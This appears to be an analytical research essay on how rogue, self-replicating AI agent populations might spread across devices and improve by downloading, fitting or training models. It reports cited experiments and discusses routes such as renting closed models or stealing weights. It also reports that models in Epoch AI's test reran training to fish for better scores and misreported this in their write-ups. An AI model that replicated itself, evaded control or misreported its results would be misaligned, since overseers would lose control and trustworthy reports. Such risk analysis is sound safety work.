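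Long sequences are difficult partly because each step adds another chance to fail. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 90 per cent of the time completes all eight in 43 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, it completes all eight in 85 per cent of attempts. A modest gain in per-step reliability can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main test, which used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 95 per cent. The smaller models could not carry out the steps in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of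 2026, based on how fast small models have improved.

Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Because the copies had the same weights, this rise directly measures how much inherited notes can help. A test of a single fresh agent may therefore underestimate what its lineage could do.

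Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, which had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they describe the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objection is a good argument against any claim that household devices are about to be overrun. It matters less for the finding about setup, because the lack of a password doesn't help an agent get a language model working once it is on the device.

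Even with the necessary skill, a population on such devices would have very little computing power. Anthropic split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a task of 10,000 tokens takes about seven hours. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that each copy would probably take a day or more. Criminals have already assembled a network of two million hijacked boxes, called Kimwolf. A network of that size would have roughly the computing power of 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in five ordinary data-centre servers.

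### Fitting a model to the job

A model that answers questions may still be of little use to the agent that installed it. It also has to call the scaffold's tools in the right format, follow the identity files and be willing to do the work. Palisade's chains show that current models can set up a basic version of this. The agents installed a scaffold and passed on a prompt along with the weights, and the new copies could act on the prompt.

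Willingness was less predictable. With the same weights throughout, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first machine, none against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Palisade varied the wording of its prompts and the targets differed, so the cause is hard to isolate, but an agent that tested a new model on one job could easily misjudge how the model would respond to the next. Fitting a model to its purpose is harder than installing it because the agent can see right away whether the server starts, whereas a refusal may appear weeks later on a task that nobody thought to try.

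Changing a few lines of a prompt takes little effort, and the earlier experiments with fixed weights suggest that changes to the scaffold can achieve a good deal more. To improve further, the agent has to train the model. At least one current model can do so with little guidance. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a model with general knowledge into a useful assistant.

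Sol trained Luna as part of OpenAI's own work, with the company's computers and software. A rogue agent would have to rent processors and collect suitable examples. Sol is also a closed model, so its ability to train Luna is no evidence that an open-weight model on a rogue agent's rented server could do the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models in the family, including Sol, below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

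### Making an improvement that nobody has published

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Epoch AI tested invention more directly. The researchers chose a recent training method that the models could not have read about, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. They measured success by how much of SDPO's gain the models achieved.

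Sol achieved 35 per cent on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after an adjustment for time. Sol also seems to have reached this result by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Knowing the SDPO method helped three models less than one might expect, and none matched the original. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 made another attempt with the text of the paper in its prompt.

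The best reason to think that rogue agents will, for some time, improve faster by downloading weights than by inventing methods is that turning a paper's idea into a working training run was hard even for the strongest models. An agent that downloads weights gets the finished result of such a run. If anyone, including SDPO's developers, publishes a model trained with SDPO, an agent can get the whole gain by transferring the file and doing some testing. At Sol's rate of 15 per cent for 3,000 hours, matching SDPO would take about seven separate inventions and 20,000 hours, assuming that the gains add up, which they usually don't.

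An experiment at Anthropic provides evidence on the other side. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The score ran from 0, if the stronger model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its full ability. According to The Decoder, two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days, while the Claude instances reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The instances exchanged findings on a forum, as members of a rogue population might.

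Those results came from small Qwen models, and they disappeared when Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4. The instances also had a server that scored every attempt. Agents seem to progress quickly when they have a reliable score, but then have trouble carrying that progress over to a setting the score did not cover, which is where a rogue population has to survive.

One comparison with one paper can't settle how inventive current models are. SDPO was also a demanding choice, and a rogue population might get by with smaller improvements. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The case for fetching improvements rather than inventing them applies to late 2026 and could soon be out of date.

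### Choosing well

Both models in Epoch AI's test also misreported what they had done. When stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

An agent that compares downloads can make the same mistake even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose ten models would each complete half of the agent's tasks in the long run, and the agent tries each one on 36 tasks. Luck alone will typically move each score about 8 percentage points away from 50 per cent, and the best of the ten will average about 63 per cent. The agent would see a 13-point gain that does not exist. Testing the winner again on new tasks would expose the mistake, but the agent has to know to do this.

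A thousand attempts help a population install a model, because success is obvious and one agent can send its working instructions to the rest. But when the population is using a noisy test to find a better model, more attempts produce more false winners. The agent that tests a model is also separate from the copies that use it. If the tester exaggerates, as Sol and Fable 5 did, every copy that trusts its report suffers the consequences.

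Some downloads are harmful. OpenClaw agents can install "skills", which are folders of instructions and code, from a public collection. In early 2026, security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills in it. Many posed as helpful tools, such as tools for trading cryptocurrency, and led to the installation of password-stealing programs. The victims were ordinary users, but a rogue agent could lose its servers if a thief took the password to its hosting account or the key to its money.

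Screening reduces this danger but does not remove it. Suppose 5 per cent of the available tools are harmful, and the agent rejects 90 per cent of those along with 10 per cent of the good ones. About 0.6 per cent of the tools that pass are harmful. After 50 installations, there is still a 25 per cent chance that the agent has installed at least one harmful tool. In a population with one founder, a harmful tool that gets past one copy's screening will probably get past the others' too.

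Genomes have a similar problem with parasitic DNA. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in a genome, whether or not this benefits the organism. Their remains make up nearly half of human DNA. Bacteria can also carry plasmids that are hard to get rid of. Some make a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote, so a cell that loses the plasmid dies.

A harmful tool could persist among agents in the same way if it spreads faster than it kills its carriers. Suppose agents with the tool leave 5 per cent fewer copies per generation, but one in ten of them also recommends it to another agent, which installs it. While the tool is rare, the ratio of carriers to other agents grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, each generation, and so doubles about every 16 generations. Freely exchanging tools helps a population adapt quickly, but it also allows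 harmful tools to spread.

Inspecting a tool before installing it helps an agent only as far as its model understands the code. A capable model may recognise at once that a tool steals passwords, but a weak one has to rely on the tool's description, which the attacker wrote.

### Where the limit lies

Downloading can make a rogue population at most as capable as the best published model that its agents can recognise, install and run. Suppose five open-weight models would complete 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent of an agent's tasks. The agent's machines lack the memory for the best model, and it cannot get the second best to work, so it can reach at most 60 per cent. If it tests the remaining models and wrongly ranks the 50 per cent model above the 60 per cent one, it will end up with 50 per cent.

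The three conditions affect a population differently. Once one agent installs a model successfully, it can tell the others how, so the population needs only one success. Agents have to find power again for every copy. Having more agents improves recognition only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The founder effect therefore also affects the choice of new weights, which might have relieved it, because agents with identical weights have to judge which weights would be better.

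How much an agent's ability limits it depends on the founder. An agent as capable as Opus 4.6 on a good rented server could probably install most of what developers publish, so it would be limited by the quality of published models and the money for hardware. A population on TV boxes would run out of computing power first. An agent at the level of GPT-5.1 might be unable to install anything, and then the pace of new releases would not affect it. But if such an agent got one better model running, that model would be better at installing the next, and after a few steps the only remaining limits could be the supply of models and the cost of running them.

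An agent can get round the limit in several ways. If it rents its model, it doesn't need to know how to install one, and it can use closed models that are months ahead of anything it could download, for as long as a provider accepts its money. An agent that stole a company's weights would also have a more capable model than any that has been published. Further training could raise a downloaded model somewhat above its published level, at least on tasks for which the population has good records. If models become able to achieve gains like SDPO's on their own, a rogue population would no longer have to wait for other people's releases, though it would still have to pay for the processors.
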